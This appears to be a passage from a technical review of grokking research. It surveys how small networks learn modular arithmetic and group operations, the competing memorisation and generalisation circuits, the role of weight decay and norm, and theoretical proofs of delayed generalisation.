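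Chughtai and colleagues tested this on an MLP with one hidden layer trained on S5. The network used two representations. One assigns 1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number, and the other assigns each reordering a four-by-four matrix. Together they explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the four-by-four representation from the logits raised the loss from nearly zero to 7.23, while removing everything except the two representations lowered it. The network learned the even-or-odd representation at around pass 250 and the four-by-four one at around pass 50,000. The even-or-odd representation can only narrow the answer from 120 possibilities to 60, so it is easy to learn but of little use alone. The three phases that Nanda and colleagues described also appeared, though they partly overlapped.

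Chughtai and colleagues then examined MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups and reported the same algorithm in all of them. But the random seed affected which representations a network learned and how many, even on identical data. They call this weak universality, meaning that networks share a family of solutions but differ in the details.

Researchers disagree even about which family of algorithms these networks learn. Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) took apart networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found circuits built on cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a group divides into. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) say in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that this refutes the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. The evidence for the matrix algorithm left room for another reading.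 In the hidden units devoted to the four-by-four matrices, the terms for ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained about 77 per cent of the variance, and the product ρ(ab) only 11 per cent. Removing the product severely damaged performance, so the network needed it, but this does not establish that the network computed it by multiplying matrices.

### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all follow one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, it must be 4, 9 or 14. Each list is a coset, and the answer is 14 because it is the only number in both.

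A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. Two such sets can be enough to pick out an answer. In the modulus 7 table, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 gets a positive score from both.

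They also prove how many frequencies a network needs, assuming that the frequencies are random and equally weighted. The number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that six frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. A modulus a thousand times larger would need 11. The networks they trained followed the logarithmic trend for both prime and composite moduli.

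Further support comes from replacing the activity of individual units with fitted sine waves. MLPs with up to four layers stayed perfectly accurate, although transformers also needed waves in a + b beyond the first layer. With modulus 66, which is not prime, networks favoured the frequencies that produce exact cosets, as one would expect if they were applying something close to the textbook theorem.

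How far this unifies the networks depends on what counts as an algorithm. Clock and pizza networks still compute differently and have different weaknesses. The template is loose enough to fit most procedures that combine a few waves, though it excludes memorising and counting on one step at a time. McCracken and colleagues tested it only on addition and rely on the work of Stander and colleagues for reorderings, so its extension to all groups is a conjecture. They also can't explain why an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns all the available frequencies, about half as many as the modulus, while adding a layer or an embedding cuts the number to a handful.

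### Pictures and other learning rules

Two studies from 2026 moved the task further from the original setting. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Pictures of the handwritten letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received two pictures and had to draw the letter for their sum. Kim and colleagues kept mirror-image sums together when splitting the data, which ruled out the copying shortcut.

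With a single picture for each letter, the model memorised the training sums and much later generalised almost perfectly. Its internal activity concentrated on four frequencies, and the trigonometric identities explained 87 to 96 per cent of the variance in the signals that Kim and colleagues used to read out the sum. With 256 pictures for each letter, the same one-layer design failed to generalise, even when they made it wider. They then added a small network before the attention step. This network sorted the pictures by letter, turning them into something like symbols, and the model reached 94 per cent accuracy on unseen sums.

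Kim and colleagues also inserted a partly noisy picture of a wrong answer during generation. The model could correct the answer if the picture was inserted early, but from step 20 of 50 it never did, and only cleaned up the wrong letter. At about the same point, the model's activity stopped concentrating on a few frequencies. The model seems to do its arithmetic first and then work on the drawing.

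Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, kept the ordinary task and changed the learning rule, the method that turns errors into weight changes. They trained MLPs on addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of wave-based computation, but the size of the circuit varied with the rule. With the usual method, backpropagation with the Adam optimiser, the weights were about as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. When every unit received an equally strong learning signal, the figure was 254.

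Four update rules fitted the training data, but their accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero for 15,000 passes. One was feedback alignment, which doesn't follow the true gradient because it sends errors back through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. This hints that following the gradient matters for finding the underlying rule as well as for fitting the data. But another of the four uses the sign of each component of the true gradient, so the problem could be departing from the gradient's direction, even when the update is computed from it. The cut-off was also fairly tight, since one successful optimiser took more than 12,000 passes to generalise after fitting its training data.

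The claim that all the successful rules produce the same computation rests on a weaker fit than Nanda and colleagues found. For most of the rules, the clock formula explained only 42 to 68 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with 95 per cent in their work. However, in the networks trained in the usual way and those with equalised signals, the fitted formula alone gave the right answer to every held-out sum, so the unexplained variance was not needed for the answers.

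### Limits of the measurements

Explained variance is a poor way to tell a clock from a pizza. When Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from the pizza formula, the clock formula explained 81 per cent of their variance, and the pizza formula explained as much of the variance in artificial clock logits. Zhong and colleagues had found that in a real pizza network the clock formula explained about 75 per cent and the pizza formula 99 per cent. The 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported is too high for a pure pizza, but 70 or 80 per cent could come from either a pizza or a noisy clock.

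Sager and colleagues therefore also measured distance irrelevance, which was above 0.97 in every run and rules out the pizza algorithm. Their MLPs have no attention, although Zhong and colleagues had linked the clock algorithm to strong attention. Distance irrelevance is calculated only from the final scores, so these networks may produce clock-like scores in another way.

The time of measurement matters too. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of directions it uses substantially. A low value suggests a simple solution with few frequencies. In MLPs learning arithmetic modulo 59, the rank at the moment of grokking was typically three to five times its eventual value, and it took at least another 10,000 steps to settle. Two groups of runs that differed only in the weight norm imposed on them had ranks of 46 and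 48 at that moment. After long training, the first was still at 42 and the second had fallen to 12. Measured only at the moment of grokking, the two solutions would have seemed similarly complex.

The overstatement was smaller, at 1.3 to 1.5 times, in a transformer trained to the end. It also depended on the network's design. In a set of shorter runs with few seeds, adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network, cut the share of the compression completed by the time of grokking from 87 to 25 per cent. In some runs the rank held steady after grokking and then collapsed a second time, so a level stretch does not always mean that compression has finished.

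Different parts of a network also settle at different times. *Beyond Neural Collapse* notes that the last layer usually shows an organised circle before the embedding does, and Truong cites a measure of agreement between frequencies that reaches its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. A single snapshot taken at the jump is therefore weak evidence about the finished solution. This doesn't undermine the clock, which Nanda and colleagues found in a network that had trained for about 26,000 passes after the end of cleanup.

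People worked out the mathematics of all these tasks long ago. Researchers already knew about Fourier transforms when they found one in a network, and they could look up the full list of representations for S5. Even so, two teams came to different conclusions about how networks combine reorderings. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task. To compute restricted loss for a grammar rule, researchers would first have to know what form the rule takes inside the network.

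## Testing the idea that two solutions compete

A network that has memorised its training sums already answers them all correctly, yet with further training it can switch to a circuit that adds. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains this switch as a competition between two circuits that both fit the training data. Training builds the memorising circuit quickly and the generalising one slowly. But the generalising circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same logits, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

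### Efficiency

The network minimises a loss with two parts:

L = L_fit + (α/2)‖θ‖²

L_fit is the usual loss on the training answers, α is the strength of weight decay, and ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still lower L_fit, but they require larger weights, which raise the weight decay penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. Moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one can lower the penalty without changing the logits, so the total loss can keep falling long after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

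On this account, grokking occurs only if the network has both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but learned more slowly.

### A model with two lookup tables

To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model in which both circuits are fixed lookup tables and training adjusts only their strengths, w_G for the generalising table and w_M for the memorising one. Both tables give the right answer on training examples, so the right answer's logit is w_G + w_M. On an unseen example, the generalising table adds w_G to the right answer's logit and the memorising table adds w_M to a wrong answer's logit, so the model gets unseen examples right once w_G is larger than w_M.

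A table of strength w has a norm of w^(1/κ) × P. Here P is its norm at strength 1, and κ describes how fast logits grow with the weights. Varma and colleagues set κ to 1.2, P to 1 for the generalising table and P to 2 for the memorising one. Suppose the right answers on training examples need a logit of 9. Three ways of supplying it have very different costs:

| w_M | w_G | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
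| 9 | 0 | 155.8 |
| 0 | 9 | 38.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 36.0 |

The mixture in the last row has the lowest possible weight-decay penalty. In general, the best ratio of w_G to w_M is (P_M/P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ)), which is 2³ = 8 here. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient table gets all the weight. The ratio does not depend on α, the strength of weight decay.

Each strength is the product of two numbers. The gradient for one number is proportional to the other, so the starting values control the speed of learning. The first number starts at zero for both tables. The second starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising table, so the generalising table's first number grows 200 times more slowly at the start.

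With all three ingredients, the model reproduced the usual curves, with held-out loss falling late. The generalising table began to grow noticeably at around step 2,500 and then largely replaced the other table. When Varma and colleagues made the generalising table the less efficient one, by raising its P to 4, that table never grew and held-out loss stayed high. When both tables learned at the same speed, held-out loss fell along with training loss, without a delay. The team did not simulate a model without a generalising table, but such a model could not answer unseen examples correctly.

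The three ingredients are therefore enough to produce grokking. But Varma and colleagues put each one into the model by hand, so the result does not show whether real networks have them.

### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit needs more norm to store each new training example, whereas a rule already covers the new example and doesn't need to change. As the dataset grows, the norm needed for a given logit should therefore rise for memorising and stay level for generalising. Memorising should be more efficient with only a handful of examples, and the rule more efficient with many. On this account, the critical dataset size is the point at which both need the same norm.

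The theory predicts that a network that has grokked will lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on a dataset well below the critical size, because memorising then becomes the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The dataset size at which it happens should not depend on the strength of weight decay, since α drops out of the ratio. Near the critical size, a network might also learn a mixture of the two solutions and reach only middling accuracy late in training, which they call semi-grokking. The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, because the network might end up using only one circuit.

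They tested these predictions with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, measuring the norm needed to produce a given logit. For memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. For generalisation, they trained networks on large parts of the addition table and used only those in which the trigonometric circuit produced over 95 per cent of the size of the logits. The norm rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed level in the generalising ones. Results varied widely between random seeds, though, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some of the generalising ones.

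To test for ungrokking, the researchers trained networks on the full table and then on small parts of it. The networks began to give wrong answers to sums that had been removed from training, even though no new examples had replaced them. Accuracy on the removed sums fell from high to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking also appeared on other arithmetic and reordering tasks, and on most of them accuracy again dropped at the same dataset size regardless of weight decay.

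Semi-grokking was harder to find. In one run, held-out accuracy rose late and settled at 83 per cent. Copying mirror-image sums cannot explain that figure, because such small training sets contain the mirror images of only 12 to 16 per cent of the held-out sums. Only about six of 200 runs clearly ended in this state. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes and then generalised fully. Varma and colleagues expect that many of the six would also have generalised fully with longer training.

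The critical size also depended on a network's history. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent accuracy with around 2,000 sums, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If only the efficiency of the two circuits mattered, the starting point would make no difference. Varma and colleagues concede that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified.

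Other experiments seem to contradict the prediction about weight decay. Power and colleagues found that weight decay halved the data a network needed on S5. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a level of weight decay below which networks fail to generalise however long they train, but it counted every run that took more than 150,000 steps as a failure. Weaker decay slows grokking, so under a time limit it will also seem to raise the amount of data required. The ungrokking test largely avoids this problem because it starts from a network that already generalises.

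### Training on wrong answers

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer MLPs on half the addition table modulo 97. To force the networks to memorise, they replaced 35 per cent of the training answers, about 1,650, with random ones, which a network can reproduce only by storing them.

Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also got nearly all the held-out sums right. At a weight decay of 5, it reproduced only some of the wrong answers. At 15, it reproduced none and gave the true sums instead, so its training accuracy was about 65 per cent while its held-out accuracy was 100 per cent. This fits the idea of efficiency, since storing each wrong answer takes extra norm and lowers the loss on just one example.

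Doshi and colleagues then measured how periodic each hidden unit's weights were. They split the weights into waves of different frequencies, squared each wave's share of the total strength, and added up the squares. The result is high if one frequency dominates and close to 1/97 if the strength is evenly spread. In the network that did both jobs, the units formed two groups, one periodic and one not.

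They next removed units one at a time. When they started with the least periodic units, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorised but still got the held-out sums right. When they started with the most periodic, it got the held-out sums wrong but kept giving the memorised answers. Different units therefore produced the memorised and rule-based answers, which means a network can still be memorising even when it is highly accurate on unseen examples.

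Pruning a finished network does not show that the two groups competed during training. The wrong answers also kept memorisation useful, unlike ordinary training data. The training curves are closer to what Varma and colleagues describe. Doshi and colleagues saw networks trained with weight decay first reach high accuracy on both sets and then unlearn the wrong answers.

Dropout and batch normalisation also worked. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, replaced memorising units with periodic ones, as weight decay did. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output, left the memorising units in place but reduced their outputs.

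### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the competition account is that some networks, including the division network of Power and colleagues, grok without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports an MLP that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while its norm rose throughout training. That MLP and those of Doshi and colleagues were trained on squared error, which does not keep falling as logits grow, so the argument from efficiency does not directly apply to them, though it should apply to the division network.

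Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that something else, perhaps a built-in bias of gradient training, favours the efficient circuit alongside weight decay. This would explain why grokking still happens without weight decay, but more slowly. Until someone measures that other effect separately, defenders of the explanation could use it to account for almost any counterexample.

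*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a different explanation of what weight decay does. After memorising, a network keeps scaling up its logits until they are so large that rounding errors halt learning. On this view, weight decay mainly prevents that growth so that learning can continue, and it need not favour one circuit over the other.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, claim to refute the idea that weight decay drives the change. They trained a teacher transformer on addition modulo 113 until it grokked. A second network then learned addition modulo 107 from a fifth of the table, with the teacher's output probabilities as an extra training signal. It generalised quickly without weight decay, and its weight norm rose. Without the teacher, networks failed to generalise even after 30,000 passes.

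This is good evidence that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary. It is weaker evidence about the critical dataset size, because the teacher supplies information that the answers alone do not. Singh and colleagues put the critical size at about 25 per cent of the table, but Varma and colleagues saw networks generalise after training on 12 to 16 per cent of it for millions of passes, so the networks without a teacher may just have needed more time.

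### Holding the norm fixed

In ordinary runs with weight decay, the norm falls. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports a median norm at grokking of 42 per cent of its value at memorisation. This correlation doesn't show that the fall causes grokking, because learning the rule could cause the fall, or something else could cause both.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by controlling the norm directly. Without that control, MLPs trained on modular addition with a given modulus and weight decay all grokked at nearly the same norm, which looked like a threshold. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The networks grokked at every level from 15 per cent below the usual value to 15 per cent above it. Raising the level by a tenth of the usual value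 roughly doubled the time they took. So the norm affects when these networks grok, but they do not have to reach a particular norm first.

This result is stronger evidence against a strict threshold than against competition. A network with a fixed total norm can still lower its loss by moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one. But Truong and colleagues did not intervene on the circuits, so they can't say whether this happened. A single rescaling had little effect because the norm soon drifted back, and the effect weakened or disappeared in networks with layer normalisation.

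The norm does not fully explain grokking either. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes an intervention that counteracts the concentration of a network's internal activity in a few directions. Networks with this intervention grokked about 8,300 steps later than untouched ones, even when the norm followed exactly the same path in both.

### Removing the delay

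In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) tried to remove the delay by changing the network's design. Yildirim rescaled the residual stream to length 1 at every stage, so that only its direction could carry information, and limited the logits to between −10 and 10. This was meant to prevent the network from using differences in the size of its internal signals to memorise.

On addition modulo 113, ordinary transformers took about 54,000 passes on average to grok. The restricted ones took about 2,400 with weight decay and 2,480 without it, and their training and held-out accuracy rose together. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in their logits preserved over 99 per cent accuracy, so they still used waves. But on S5, none of the 20 restricted networks generalised within 100,000 passes, while eight of the ten ordinary ones did.

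The restricted networks still fitted the S5 training data perfectly, so the design had not stopped them from memorising. It seems to make waves easier to learn, which helps with modular addition but not with reorderings. On the competition account, Yildirim's design meant the generalising circuit was no longer slow to learn, so the delay vanished, as it did in the model with two lookup tables. The success without weight decay still needs another explanation.

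Yildirim also removed the delay in ordinary transformers by making attention weight every token equally. Yildirim's explanation is that the network then cannot distinguish 3 + 4 from 4 + 3, so it cannot memorise them separately. But ordinary transformers with the same fixed attention reached about 99 per cent accuracy on S5, where order usually matters. They must still have received information about order, so the explanation cannot be quite right.

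Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, trace the delay to attention. In their version of the task, the input has five tokens, and only the two numbers matter. The MLP can memorise the training sums before attention has learned to focus on the numbers. Once the MLP has done so, the loss is close to zero, so attention receives almost no gradient. Weight decay then has to erode the memorised answers before attention can improve.

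To test this, they added a penalty for attention that differed from the ideal of half on each number. The penalty is β × ln(0.5/x), where β sets its strength and x is the share of attention each number gets. It is 0.92β when attention is spread evenly over the five tokens and 0.11β when each number gets 45 per cent. Unlike the ordinary gradient, the penalty's gradient persists after the network has memorised its training data. Networks grokked sooner as β increased, with the delay roughly proportional to 1/β until it reached a minimum.

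In another test, Hidajat and colleagues kept the MLP's norm in the range thought to favour generalisation but forced attention onto the irrelevant tokens, and accuracy stayed at chance. This proves little, because a network that never receives the two numbers cannot add them. The penalty is better evidence, since it varies the length of the delay in networks that could learn the task without it. But it also gives the network information about which tokens matter, which is part of what it has to learn.

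Attention can't be the general cause of grokking, because MLPs have no attention and also grok. It may still explain why transformers learn the generalising circuit slowly, a question that Varma and colleagues left open. If so, Hidajat and colleagues' work adds to the competition account instead of replacing it.

### What an intervention can establish

An intervention can show that a quantity affects progress rather than merely tracking it. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) reports a well-controlled example. During the delay, networks gradually line up with certain internal directions. Rotating a network towards those directions partway through training cut the delay by a factor of 2.2, and it helped with all five random seeds. Stopping and restarting without the rotation reproduced the original run exactly, so the interruption did not cause the improvement. A later rotation helped less,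 as one would expect if the network had already partly lined up with those directions.

Most interventions are less specific. Yildirim's design changes the scale of the logits, the gradients and the kinds of solution that are easy to learn, so its success cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. Blocking a process can show that grokking depends on it, but not that strengthening it would speed grokking up. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found that suppressing one training signal delayed or prevented grokking on three kinds of task, but boosting it had no effect on modular arithmetic.

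None of these experiments changed only one circuit's efficiency while keeping its learning speed the same. Varma and colleagues did that in their model with two lookup tables, but nobody has done it in a trained network. Changing the dataset size comes closest, because it changes the efficiency of memorising but should not change that of the rule.

### Measuring efficiency in advance

The competition account would be circular if "efficient" only meant "whatever the network ends up using". The random-answer networks let researchers avoid this problem for memorising, by measuring its efficiency before they train on the real table. Random answers somewhat understate that efficiency, because a network learning real addition can store one answer for both 3 + 4 and 4 + 3.

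The efficiency of the generalising circuit is harder to measure in advance. Varma and colleagues measured it in networks that had already generalised, which they identified by the known trigonometric circuit. Their measurement can help predict new runs on the same task, but not runs on a task that no network has yet learned. Because results vary between seeds, it can only help predict typical runs. When both circuits are present during training, their method of separating the logits tends to overestimate the trigonometric circuit's contribution and underestimate the memorising circuit's.

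Song and Ye had some success predicting grokking from speed instead of efficiency. They measured how long their networks took to memorise random answers and to learn modular division, and predicted from these times that no size of network would grok consistently once the modulus passed about 168. They found five cases of grokking at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, but none at the larger moduli they tried. The prediction also relied on earlier runs that had learned the rule.

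The idea would be harder still to test in language models. Varma and colleagues point out that grokking on arithmetic depends on having one fast, inefficient group of circuits and one slow, efficient group, with nothing in between. A language model combines many circuits for spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic, probably with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. No single circuit fits all the training data, so it is unclear how to compare their efficiency.

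## Proofs, and delays in models that learn no rule

Theorists have simplified the network or the task until they could prove that generalisation must be delayed. Some of their proofs describe networks that learn new features after fitting their data. Others show that linear models can also generalise very late, although they have no rule to learn.

### From fixed features to new ones

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, studied networks with large initial weights and small weight decay. They assumed that the network is smooth, that its outputs all start at zero, and that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, as it does in many plain networks with L layers.

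Let the initial weights be αθ₀, where θ₀ is fixed and α sets the scale. Let λ be the strength of weight decay, which shrinks as a power of α. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For any fraction ε between 0 and 1, as α grows without limit:

1. At time (1 − ε) ln(α)/λ, the network gives the same answers as a kernel solution, up to a common scale in classification.
2. By time (1 + ε) ln(α)/λ, the network has reached a minimum-norm solution in regression, or the direction of a maximum-margin solution in classification.

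A kernel solution is a linear model whose fixed features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at the start of training. A minimum-norm solution fits the training data with the smallest possible weights. For weights of a given size, a maximum-margin solution maximises the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong answer in the training data.

The waiting time comes from the scale of the weights. While the network is in the kernel regime, weight decay shrinks its weights to about αe^(−λt) times θ₀, and their direction hardly changes. The output is then roughly (αe^(−λt))^L times the inner product of the fixed features and the small change in direction. With two layers and α = 100, that multiplier starts at 10,000, so the network can fit the training data with tiny changes in direction that leave its features almost unchanged. The multiplier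 falls to 1 at time ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6/λ. From then on, the network can fit the data only by changing the direction of its weights substantially, which also changes its features. Halving λ from 0.001 to 0.0005 delays this point from about 4,600 to about 9,200.

Omnigrok gives the same formula for the delay but does not explain why a moderate norm should help. In a network of this kind, halving every weight rescales all the scores without changing which is highest, so a smaller norm cannot improve the answers by itself. According to Lyu and colleagues, a smaller norm helps because it forces the direction of the weight vector to change.

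One example from Lyu and colleagues is a "diagonal" network, in which the weight on input k is u_k² − v_k² and training adjusts u and v. Suppose the right answer is always twice the first input, and the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and answer 4. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 4 fit it. The kernel solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, w = (1.6, 0.8). The late solution minimises the squared norm of u and v, which is equivalent to minimising |w₁| + |w₂|. This gives w = (2, 0), the true rule. They also tested a classification version with 100,000 inputs, of which only three mattered, and 256 training examples. The network fitted the examples quickly and reached 100 per cent test accuracy after a sharp, late transition.

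They also trained a model to fill in an ordinary 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5 per cent of its entries. They proved that the kernel solution fills a blank with its mirror-image entry if that is in the training data, and with 0 if it isn't, which is the copying shortcut from the five-hour table. The model fitted its training entries in about ten steps, but its test loss dropped only after about a million.

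The late solution can also generalise worse than the early one, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. They built a classification task that suited the early kernel solution, and the network's test accuracy reached 100 per cent before falling to nearly 50 per cent.

The theorem guarantees only that the late solution satisfies the usual first-order conditions for an optimum. In the diagonal example, the weights (0, 4) also satisfy these conditions, although they are wrong on almost every other input. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, conclude that the theorem does not strictly imply grokking. For the multiplication table, Lyu and colleagues proved that training eventually recovers the missing entries, given enough data, but they did not prove when this happens.

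### Lazy and rich training

Researchers also call the kernel regime lazy training and the later phase rich training or feature learning. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* uses this distinction in a broader account that does not depend on weight decay. According to this account, a network generalises late under three conditions:

- Its initial features suit the task badly.
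- The training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that test loss follows training loss all the way down.
- Training starts in the lazy regime, so that the network does not learn new features at once.

The condition on data matches the range of dataset sizes in which Power and colleagues saw long delays, and the account fits Omnigrok's explanation of why delays are hard to produce on handwritten digits. Changing how lazy the training was also controlled grokking on digits, in one-layer transformers, and in networks that learned to imitate other networks.

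This is compatible with the competition between circuits, because the efficient circuit could form through feature learning. But it gives no special role to a falling norm, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between norm and delay as unclear.

### A formula for the delay

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* does give the norm the central role:

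T_grok − T_mem = Θ( (1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post) )

T_mem is the step at which the network memorises, and T_grok is the step at which it generalises. V_mem is its squared norm at memorisation, V_post is its squared norm after grokking, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. Θ means the formula holds up to a constant factor.

The derivation assumes that the network can fit all its training data and behaves almost linearly once it has. Solutions that memorise the data must have a larger norm than the one that implements the rule, and the network must reach one of them before weight decay shrinks its weights too far. This last condition fails for plain gradient descent at the paper's usual settings. In all ten runs, the weights collapsed towards zero before the network had memorised anything.

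As an example, take addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The squared norm fell from 4,297 to 307, a ratio of 14, whose logarithm is 2.64. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so on its own it shrinks the squared norm by about 0.002 of its value per step. The predicted delay is 2.64/0.002, or about 1,320 steps, and the average delay was 950. The same calculation for the smallest and largest moduli in the experiment gives:

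| Modulus | V_mem | V_post | Predicted delay (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,680 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,320 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,010 | 585 |

The predicted delays are in the right order and of the right size, but the measured delays vary much more. The squared norm shrank more slowly than it would under weight decay alone, at a fitted rate of about 0.00145, presumably because minimising the training loss counteracted the decay. Using that rate would raise the prediction for modulus 97 to about 1,800 steps, nearly twice the measured delay.

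A deeper problem is that the derivation treats the network as generalising once its norm has fallen to V_post, which is close to assuming the result. When Truong, Doan and colleagues held the norm fixed, networks grokked at norms well above and below the usual one. The formula is therefore better as a rough estimate of how long weight decay takes than as an explanation of what the network learns in that time.

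### Which features emerge

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) uses the gradient to derive the features that a network will learn for group arithmetic. Neither the kernel theorem nor the delay law identifies these features. The paper analyses a network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, and divides training into three stages. A conference version appeared as *Li2* (2026).

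In the lazy stage, the output layer fits the training answers using the random features of the hidden layer. The hidden layer receives mostly noise until the output layer has fitted the data. It then receives a weak but useful signal, whose strength is proportional to the weight decay.

In the next stage, each hidden unit learns independently of the others. Its weights w climb towards a peak of the function

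E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

Here X contains the training inputs, σ is the activation function, and Y contains the correct answer for each example, with each column shifted to average zero. E is large when the unit's activity differs strongly between sums with different answers.

For modular addition with an odd modulus and units that square their input, Tian proves that every peak of E is a wave of a single frequency. Such waves are useful because they make a unit's average activity depend on the answer. A unit that computes (cos(wa) + cos(wb))², where w is now the frequency, produces the term 2cos(wa)cos(wb), which equals cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b)). Over all pairs with the same sum, the second part averages to zero, leaving the first, which depends only on the sum. For other groups, each peak belongs to only one of the group's basic matrix representations, like those that Chughtai and colleagues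 found in trained networks.

In the last stage, the units interact. Units with similar features push each other apart, and the gradient concentrates on features that the network still lacks.

Tian also proves that, for modulus M, a random sample of about M ln M sums, up to a constant factor, is enough to keep the useful peaks in place. The required share of the table therefore falls as (ln M)/M, so it is nearly seven times smaller for modulus 997 than for 97. The boundary in trained networks followed this trend. With too little data, E can have peaks that correspond to memorising, though Tian proves this only for the extreme case in which all the training sums have the same answer. Near the boundary, the outcome can depend on the learning rate. With a fifth of the table for modulus 127, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to waves, and 0.005 led to memorising.

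These results supply part of what the competition account lacked by deriving the efficient solution from the gradient and showing that 2M − 2 hidden units are enough for it. For modulus 97 that is 192 units, whereas storing every sum in its own unit would take 9,409. The proofs rely on several simplifications, including the squared activation and hidden weights that are still nearly random when feature learning begins.

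### Late generalisation without a rule

A model with two weights can reproduce the delay. Its answer to the inputs (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights happen to start at 3. The only training example is (1, 0), whose right answer is 1. The held-out example is (0, 1), whose right answer is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001, training goes as follows:

| Step | Answer to (1, 0), should be 1 | Answer to (0, 1), should be 0 |
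|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 2.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.71 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 40,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

If an answer within 0.1 counts as correct, the model gets the training example right from step 29 and the held-out example right from about step 34,000. Halving the weight decay would roughly double the 34,000 steps. But the model has learned nothing about the second input, because the training example contains no information about w₂. Weight decay shrank a random starting value toward 0, which happened to be the right answer. If the right answer had been 3, the same training would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

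Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay λ, when the model has many more weights than training examples. Training quickly corrects the part of the weights that affects the model's answers to the training examples. The rest shrinks slowly, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate. Most of their linear experiments used 1,000 weights, 100 examples, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. For that setting, their bounds imply that training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. They describe this as the first complete proof of grokking, from early fitting through a long delay to eventual generalisation.

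Eventual success means very little in that setting, because the inputs are scaled so that a model that always answered 0 would have an average squared error of 0.001, which easily passes the test. Training mostly has to remove the effect of the model's random starting weights. The 100 training examples cover only a tenth of the 1,000 directions in which the true weights could lie.

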